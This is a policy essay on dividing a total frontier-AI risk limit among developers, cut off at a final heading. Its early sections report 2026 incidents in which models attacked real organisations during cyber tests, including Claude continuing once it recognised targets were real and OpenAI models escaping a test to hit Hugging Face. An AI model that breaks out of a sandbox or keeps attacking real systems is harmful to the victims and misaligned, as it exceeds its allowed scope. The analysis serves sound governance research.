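In 2026, a common cause affected four of the largest developers. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities before release, ran exercises in which models had to break into simulated computer systems. The exercises should have been isolated from the internet, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Some models attacked real systems, apparently treating them as part of the exercise.

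Anthropic was the first to disclose such incidents, on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed one affected company on 5 August. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered systems at three companies in May.

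*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concern the same issue. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a separate incident. Those models escaped from a test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open.

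If four developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of such a failure in a given period, the chance that all four would fail would be 1 in 10,000. But one supplier was behind all four tests, which makes four failures much less surprising. The disclosures are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence about how often developers lose control of their models.

The number of incidents is in dispute. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and says the disclosures are not materially separate incidents. But Anthropic reports three different scenarios. In one, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey,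 objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, and the distinction matters for any limit on the number of incidents or their combined harm, though not for a limit on the chance of at least one incident. The victims also cannot simply be added up across models, because Irregular says that different models targeted the same real domain.

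The developers also described their responsibility differently. Meta attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic acknowledged that many factors had contributed, but said it was approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. Anthropic's approach is safer for apportioning risk. Irregular does not train frontier models, so a scheme that covers only developers would give it no share and would leave any risk assigned to it out of the total.

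The models behaved differently despite the common cause. In all four runs that affected the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. A newer Anthropic research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. Gemini stopped by itself in all three of its incidents, a Google security executive said in The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. These differences suggest that a developer's own training can limit the damage from a supplier's mistake, but the evidence is weak because there were so few cases and the tests were not designed for comparison.

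The harm in these incidents was far below any catastrophe threshold. But developers are starting to share safety assessors, which could create another common cause. METR examined the Hugging Face attack and is now investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements for further assessments with METR and three other organisations. If METR's methods missed some kind of dangerous behaviour, it could go unnoticed at both companies. Assessing both could also help METR recognise a problem at one company that it had already seen at the other.

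### Does competition make each developer more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that it does. In its mathematical model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

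The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If there are n teams, the maximum ability is 1 and each team knows only its own ability, the equilibrium is:

s = c ÷ (1 + e(n − 1))

A team with an ability of 0.8 and one bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.4, so if it wins there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. With four bitter rivals, it chooses 0.16, and the chance rises to 84 percent. Only the number of rivals has changed, so an assessment that ignored them would miss the increase. Averaged over all possible abilities, the chance of disaster rises from about 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five.

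Adding a competitor sometimes makes the race less dangerous. At an enmity of 0.1, adding a third team lowers the average chance of disaster from 39.4 to 37.5 percent. The extra team makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough to win without sacrificing much safety, and at low enmity this outweighs the added competitive pressure.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. If two bitter rivals know neither their own ability nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each learns its own ability, the average chance rises to 67 percent, because weak teams take large risks to win and strong teams don't add enough caution to offset this.

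These percentages are not forecasts, and real competition may well be less harsh than the model. In the model, safety only slows a team down, but real customers may prefer an AI model that follows instructions reliably. The model's winner also takes everything, but in reality OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell AI models at the same time. The modeled race happens only once, so teams cannot learn from a rival's accident, punish a rival for neglecting safety, or keep an agreement because they expect to compete again. Regulators could also change the result by penalizing unsafe shortcuts.

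The model is also a poor source of numbers for apportionment. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, so there is a single risk that depends on everyone's choices, rather than five risks to add up. The model supports the claim that rivals can make one another less careful, but an authority couldn't use it to decide whether the effect in the earlier example should be 0.5 × 10^-3, a tenth of that, or ten times as much.

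Company policies provide more direct evidence that developers affect one another, such as the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. This is weaker evidence than a case in which a company actually did so. But if developers did imitate one another, the effect could be large. Suppose that five developers each have a risk of 10^-3, and one doubles its risk. The sum rises by 10^-3 if the others don't change theirs, and by 5 × 10^-3 if they all double theirs too.

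Statements by the companies' leaders also suggest that they feel this pressure. Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has backed calls from other AI leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to slow research collectively. A developer whose caution did not depend on its rivals would have less reason to wait for them before slowing down. Executives could also have other motives for such calls, such as holding back competitors.

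AI agents can affect one another without any competitive pressure between their developers. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing models from OpenAI and another developer. One agent publicly exposed a login token for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its model, then found the token and used it while looking for a way into the test's simulated network. The institute said it had found no harm. Still, an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol alone could not have included this route, because the token would not have been there.

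### Warnings and shared defences

Developers can also make one another safer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its test records for similar behaviour. By 24 July it had found its three incidents, and on 27 July it told Irregular about them. Irregular notified OpenAI of the related problem on 29 July and disabled the faulty test.

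The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions, and the earliest incidents dated back to April. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the fault might have continued longer. In this case, a failure at one developer helped others discover a different failure of their own.

Effects like this can make the total smaller than separate assessments suggest. If each of the five developers lowered every other's risk by 10^-4, each would be at 6 × 10^-4 instead of 10^-3:

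5 × (10^-3 − 4 × 10^-4) = 3 × 10^-3

The authority would then hold the industry to a stricter limit than it intended. This mistake is much less serious than allowing three times T, but it could lead the authority to refuse a new developer even though the total risk would have stayed within the intended limit.

A warning, however, helps only if someone survives to act on it and the developer is willing to publish it. Over about seven weeks, the four companies disclosed their incidents in Irregular's tests, although Irregular says it had told all of them by late July. Hassabis has also supported common reporting standards and more sharing of safety data. Such standards would make other developers less dependent on each company's choice of when to disclose an incident.

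Shared defences can reduce risk and increase correlation at the same time. Suppose that five independent developers, each with a 10^-3 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, adopt the same containment software. The software halves each developer's risk, but when it fails, it fails for all of them. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 0.00499 to 0.0005, or about a tenth. The chance that all five fail in the same year rises from 1 in a thousand trillion to 1 in 2,000. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse five simultaneous catastrophes would be than one. An authority concerned only with the chance of at least one catastrophe should welcome the shared software, but an authority that fears a disaster too large to recover from might prefer each developer to build its own.

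### Who could estimate the interactions?

To correct every share for interaction, an authority would need to know how much each developer raises or lowers the risk from each of the others. That means 20 effects for five developers and 90 for ten. These counts include only effects between pairs, but three companies in a close race may behave differently from any two of them. Jackson and colleagues conclude that current risk models cannot handle the number of variables in AI risk or how they affect one another. Some simpler models treat the variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

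The developers could not make the correction themselves, because none knows what its rivals are about to release or how carefully they have tested it. Giving them that information would make their estimates more accurate but, judging by the race model, it could also make them less cautious. The authority could instead collect the information in confidence and work out every developer's risk itself. It would then have to understand the whole industry, which fixed shares were supposed to make unnecessary, and it would still have to decide whether to count an interaction against the developer that causes it or the one whose risk goes up.

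## Can shares stay fixed while AI systems keep changing?

An authority assesses a system at one moment, but the share it grants has to hold for a year or longer. In aviation this works because a certified design stays the same until somebody deliberately changes it. For any modification, the FAA expects at least a check of how the change affects the original safety assessment. The check may produce a statement that the original assessment still applies or a plan for gathering new evidence. A company that modifies another manufacturer's aircraft and cannot get the original manufacturer's data might have to write its own assessment of the parts it changes and any others the change affects.

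The FAA also considers how long a known problem may go unrepaired. An airline can fly a plane with some equipment out of order, but if that makes a catastrophic failure more likely, there may have to be a limit on how many flights or hours the plane can fly that way.

An AI model can change a great deal after its assessment without any single change looking like a redesign. Its developer may fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose), connect it to new tools or give it a memory of earlier sessions, and customers may find uses that nobody tested. If the share belongs to a developer for a calendar year, it also has to cover every new model the developer finishes that year.

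### How fast are capabilities growing?

The best-known measure of how fast AI systems are changing is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks for public models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI agents the same tasks. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the agent takes.

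From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, according to METR (2026). It has since grown faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fitted a trend to METR's results since late 2024, using the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, and found that it doubled about every four months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also covers the institute's own hacking tests, where it estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

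The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. In May 2026, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using, and AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

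AI models also may not become more dangerous at a steady rate, even if the doubling is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. An AI model can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

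Progress in everyday work may be slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the time horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, with large differences between kinds of work. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models were still weaker at work that needs judgment, and that METR's staff did not find any of the models' evaluation designs useful.

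Hacking may follow the faster trend, because an attacker can tell whether an attempt has worked. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was responding to the intrusions and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

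### What a year of growth does to a share

Suppose that a developer keeps its safeguards the same and that its risk grows in step with a measure that doubles every four months. Nobody has shown that risk behaves this way, but the assumption makes the effect easy to calculate. If the developer starts the year exactly at its share of 10^-4 a year, its rate of risk after t months is:

r(t) = 10^-4 × 2^(t/4)

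After twelve months the rate is 8 × 10^-4, and its average over the year is about 3.4 × 10^-4. Ten such developers would together have an average risk of 3.4 × 10^-3, more than three times a target T of 10^-3, even though every file was accurate on 1 January. With METR's older doubling time of 196 days, the rate would still rise 3.6-fold over the year, and the average would be about twice the share.

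The real curve could be gentler, because defenders also get better tools. It could also be much less smooth, because a model that can complete nine of the ten steps in an attack may add little risk, while a slightly better one that completes all ten may add a lot.

The developer could still stay within a fixed share by strengthening its safeguards as fast as its models improve, but under the same assumption it would have to halve the remaining risk every four months. The safeguards would need to be 8 times as effective after one year and 512 times as effective after three.

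### Which system holds the share?

An authority has to decide what belongs to a system before it can decide whether the system has changed. An AI model works through a harness, the software that passes it information, runs its tools and manages its memory. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing long tasks. If a capability threshold had been set at 80 percent, Astra would have crossed it only with the second harness.

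The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but it can understate what a determined user could achieve. Testing the system as the developer sells it is more realistic, but the developer may update that system every few weeks, and business customers often build their own harnesses. Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing the whole system, including its tools and interfaces. That is right in principle, but the recommendation doesn't specify whose tools to include.

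A model can also do more when a user lets it process more tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). AISI capped its hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time. Without the cap, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon. In its larger simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected that a higher limit would probably improve the results.

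A model can change even while its name stays the same. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The safest choice would be to assess the model with the strongest harness and the largest budget that a capable attacker could plausibly use, and with the safeguards as the developer actually runs them. That would prevent a developer from meeting its share by choosing a weak test. But the result would cover only the harnesses that exist on the day of the test, and a better harness developed later could raise the risk without any change to the model.

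### Before release and beyond recall

A share that starts when a model goes on sale would not cover the earlier months when the developer's own staff use it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access to unreleased models and internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's estimate was higher because it included models not yet public.

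METR thought about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI in the company's own research, though it stressed that the figure was very uncertain. If the figure is roughly right, internal use is a source of hazard and also makes every other assessment go out of date sooner. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Internal use can also grow quickly without a release. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. They do not need the state's approval before they use a model internally.

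Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how the model is changed. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, remove its safeguards or connect it to a better harness. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results are better evidence of what a comparable open model could do than of what the Astra sold to customers could do. An authority could follow aviation's example and require anyone who modifies a model to write a new assessment, but it would have to find those people and decide who is responsible for the added risk. Copies also stay in use for years, so a model published in 2026 could use up part of the risk total for 2028, when better harnesses may have made it more dangerous.

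### Could a margin absorb the growth?

One remedy is to require a developer to start well below its share. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and to account for capability improvements that come after the assessment. It does not specify the margin's size.

If the risk rate doubles every four months, a developer with a share of 10^-4 would have to start the year at about 3 × 10^-5 to keep its average for the year within that share. It would end the year at 2.4 × 10^-4 and need much stronger safeguards before the next year began. To keep the rate below 10^-4 throughout the year, it would have to start at 1.25 × 10^-5, an eighth of its share. Estimates of catastrophic risk are often uncertain by more than a factor of eight, so an authority could rarely tell whether the developer had left that margin.

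A margin based on steady growth also gives no protection against a jump. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so an authority that multiplied the model's success rate by eight to allow for a year's progress would still have expected a rate of zero.

### Reassessing when something changes

Aviation deals with change by reassessing after a modification. The Code of Practice calls for developers to plan evaluations at trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or new tools. Developers must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if a change seriously undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

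Anthropic's May 2025 policy required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computing. Comparing each model with the last one assessed is a good rule because it prevents many small updates from adding up unnoticed. But if risk doubled every four months, it could reach 2.8 times its starting level before the six months were over.

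A trigger works only if it measures what is driving the change. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up at Anthropic, so a trigger based only on training compute could have missed it. A trigger can also be too vague, like the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research in Anthropic's current policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's findings, quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that this threshold seems to have been crossed already. If it takes an outside investigation to show whether a company has passed a threshold, the reassessment will start late.

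The review also takes time. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, about eleven weeks. If risk doubled every four months, it would grow by 56 percent in that time.

### Approvals that expire

An authority could instead let every approval expire after a set period, so that the developer has to show again that it is within its share. This would catch changes that no trigger covers, including better harnesses built by people outside the developer. The table assumes a four-month doubling time and a developer that strengthens its safeguards enough at each renewal to return to 10^-4.

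| Time between renewals | Risk just before renewal | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| 3 months | 1.7 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 × 10^-4 | 1.8 × 10^-4 |
| 12 months | 8 × 10^-4 | 3.4 × 10^-4 |

The Code of Practice comes closest to this. It asks developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that have not changed. But a model does not automatically come off the market if its report is late.

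Monthly renewal would keep the excess small, but METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, which is only one input to a risk estimate. An investigation like the one at Anthropic would take up most of a three-month approval period. If the review ran late, the authority would have to either extend an approval it knew was out of date or shut down a service that customers rely on, which it could not do for a model with open weights.

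The tests also go out of date. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. In that time, a measure that doubles every four months grows 2.4-fold. After seeing the results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

### Shares that shrink on a schedule

A share stated as a probability of catastrophe does not need to shrink just because models improve, since T has not changed. But authorities will probably enforce it through a limit on something easier to measure, and that limit does need to tighten. Suppose a developer uses exactly its full share when its filters let through 1 percent of dangerous requests. If each successful request becomes twice as dangerous every four months, the permitted failure rate has to fall to 0.5 percent after four months, 0.25 percent after eight and 0.125 percent after twelve.

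Neither the Code of Practice nor the company policies contain such a schedule, because they do not set shares. A schedule would let developers plan ahead, and it would keep tightening even if the authority fell behind with its reviews. But it depends entirely on predicting the right pace. If the authority had relied on AISI's estimate of November 2025, it would have halved the permitted failure rate every eight months, to 0.35 percent after a year. At the pace AISI estimated three months later, the developer would have needed a rate of 0.17 percent to stay within its share, so following the schedule would have put it at about twice that share.

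The authority could also tighten too quickly. If Naam is right that AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests, developers might have to block many harmless requests to meet a limit that the actual risk did not justify. The authority could avoid both errors by basing each cut on new measurements, but then developers would no longer know their limits in advance.

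## Does anyone control all the sources of frontier AI risk?

An authority can shorten approvals or tighten limits only for the developers it controls, and risk may move to the ones it doesn't. Full control consists of five powers:

- to set the total, T
- to know every holder of a share, and anyone operating without one
- to refuse entry to a newcomer
- to change shares it has already granted
- to punish a holder that exceeds its share

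Aviation regulators have all five over the aircraft they certify. They set the permitted failure rates, and a manufacturer has to apply to them before a new type can carry passengers, so they know about every type and can reject it. They can order changes to aircraft already in service or ground them, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. They can also fine manufacturers. The FAA's authority ends at the US border, but other countries certify aircraft in much the same way, so few of them would accept an aircraft the FAA had rejected.

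### Who has these powers over AI?

No authority limits the total risk from frontier AI, so none can assign developers shares of it. The table compares the nearest equivalents, such as the power to change a developer's safety duties rather than its share of the total risk.

| Authority or agreement | Set a total? | Know every developer? | Refuse entry? | Change what it requires of a developer? | Punish? | Out of reach |
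|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | No | Mostly, since developers must notify it of their most capable models | Only by restricting a model's access to the market | Yes, by ordering corrections | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Models nobody offers in the EU, and purely military uses |
| California | No | Partly, through reports | No | Only by changing the law | Up to $1 million per violation | Most duties don't apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or less |
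| New York, from January 2027 | No | Large developers must register | No | Within limits, through state rules | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Smaller developers |
| White House accord | No | Only the six signatories | No | No | No | Everyone else, and any signatory that stops complying |
| China's rules on generative AI | No | Those that offer services to the mainland public | Yes, for public services | Yes | Yes, including suspension | Models not offered to the mainland public |
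| US-China dialogue | No | No | No | No | No | All developers |

The European Commission comes closest to full control. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But developers don't need the office's approval to release a model, so the office would usually have to remove a dangerous model from the market instead of keeping it out.

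So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One was about safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of their safety incidents, including how many there had been, whereas aviation regulators don't normally have to ask a manufacturer for its number of crashes.

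Uuk also describes an open letter that urged the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission also lacks an agreed way to measure excess risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but that experts do not agree on what that means. The Commission could therefore fine a developer much more easily for failing to assess its risk than for posing too much risk.

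Fines could also provoke a political backlash. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

### Voluntary control in the United States

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, Trump ordered a scheme that allows developers to let the government examine models before release. On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work.

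The accord is not legally enforceable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common test method. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law.

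Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its task as coordinating federal policy and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

California and New York have binding laws, but these mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither state requires a licence to train or release a model. California's largest fine for a single violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer subject to its main duties.

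### China, and its dialogue with the United States

China's rules are closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the rules mostly concern content, and they do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

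In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue could help each government learn about dangers sooner, but it gives neither any power over the other's developers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither statement mentions limits or inspections. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

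### Why nobody can recall a published model

Even an authority that legally held all five powers would lose most of them over a model once its developer published the weights. It could order the developer to stop distributing the weights and order websites to remove them, but it could not find and delete every private copy. A licence that forbids dangerous uses restrains only people who choose to obey it or whom the authority can identify.

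The authority can still punish the developer, but punishment does not remove the copies, so it has to use its power to refuse before the weights are published. A general ban on publishing weights would have real drawbacks, because published weights let outside researchers study a model and let users run it without depending on one company.

The risk from published models also limits what the authority can do later. Suppose T is 10^-3 a year and published models account for 2 × 10^-4, which leaves 8 × 10^-4 for developers the authority controls. If the authority later lowers T to 5 × 10^-4, those developers have to share 3 × 10^-4, so their allowance falls by 62.5 percent although T fell by only half. If published models already accounted for 6 × 10^-4, the authority could not meet the new limit even by closing every developer.

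The risk from a published model can rise as harnesses improve, but it may fall as defences get better or attackers switch to newer models. The authority can help defenders, but it cannot reduce the model's share.

A developer that never publishes its model weights could still lose control of them through theft, which has the same effect as publication. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Such security would probably require help from national security agencies.

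### Can one developer keep to its share alone?

A developer that holds back may lose customers, staff and influence to rivals that don't. The clearest example is Anthropic, which described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

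Anthropic explained that some of its assumptions had proved wrong. It had hoped that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth first. Anthropic also thought it might be impossible for a single company to put the strongest safeguards in place.

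Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and commits the company to publishing a list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

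Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some have concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth much. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments and other companies to act. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would have the same effect. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own policies. They think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes the problem requires collective action.

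Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let it relax its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. They prefer honesty about these constraints to a promise the company would not keep. Their preference is reasonable, but the old promise could never have served as a share of a total risk target, because Anthropic could change it without anyone else's consent.

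Anthropic's argument depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose a careful developer has a risk of 1 × 10^-4 a year and its rivals have a combined risk of 4 × 10^-4. If the careful developer shuts down, the total falls only if the rivals' risk rises by less than a quarter. Their risk might rise more than that if they take over its customers or had relied on its safety research. It might fall if the shutdown led governments to restrict all developers. Nobody has measured these effects, and a developer that wants to keep selling its models has an interest in believing that a pause would backfire.

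An authority with power over all the developers could remove this dilemma by making the rivals stop too. If it had power over only some developers, it would protect a careful developer in that group from competition by the others in it, but not from developers outside it.

### Is control less scattered than it looks?

An authority would need to control fairly few companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are all American, so one US law could cover most of the leading developers. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

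If the United States and China both licensed their developers, the licences would cover nearly all frontier training. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI is too widespread to govern. The two governments have chosen not to use that power to limit total risk, but this could change. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and at least one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development. Trump could still veto a law requiring a pause.

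A US licensing authority could inspect models before training or release, refuse a licence and order a company to reduce its risk. It would still have to set aside part of T for foreign developers and for models already published. If T were 10^-3 and these outside sources accounted for 4 × 10^-4, American developers would have 6 × 10^-4 to share. If the outside risk then doubled, the American allowance would fall by two-thirds, to 2 × 10^-4, even if no American company had become more dangerous. The authority would have trouble checking whether outside risk had doubled, because it would have no right to inspect foreign developers.

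### What control over chips could achieve

An authority could also regulate chips, which are easier to track than software because a large training run needs thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of electricity. It could record who buys them, require a licence for large clusters and refuse to supply a company that breaks the rules.

The US government can use this power across borders through export controls, but buyers can find ways around them. Bessent has said that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries, so the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on 16 November 2026. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts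 US-based companies.

Restrictions can also encourage a country to make its own chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to do this. He thinks China is probably many years behind, though as a member of the government that set the controls, he has a reason to say they work. If he is right, the controls may work for years, but they will weaken as China catches up.

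A limit on chips also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, so a developer could train it with an eighth of the chips. Once the model exists, a criminal group can run it with far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. The authority could keep lowering its limit, but it would then have to supervise many more companies, most of which pose little danger.

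Chip controls are therefore most useful for identifying companies that plan large training runs and for preventing some of them from entering the field. They would not help an authority judge whether a developer was within its share of the risk target, because computing power is a poor measure of risk.

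## Can a limit be divided among states that no authority controls?

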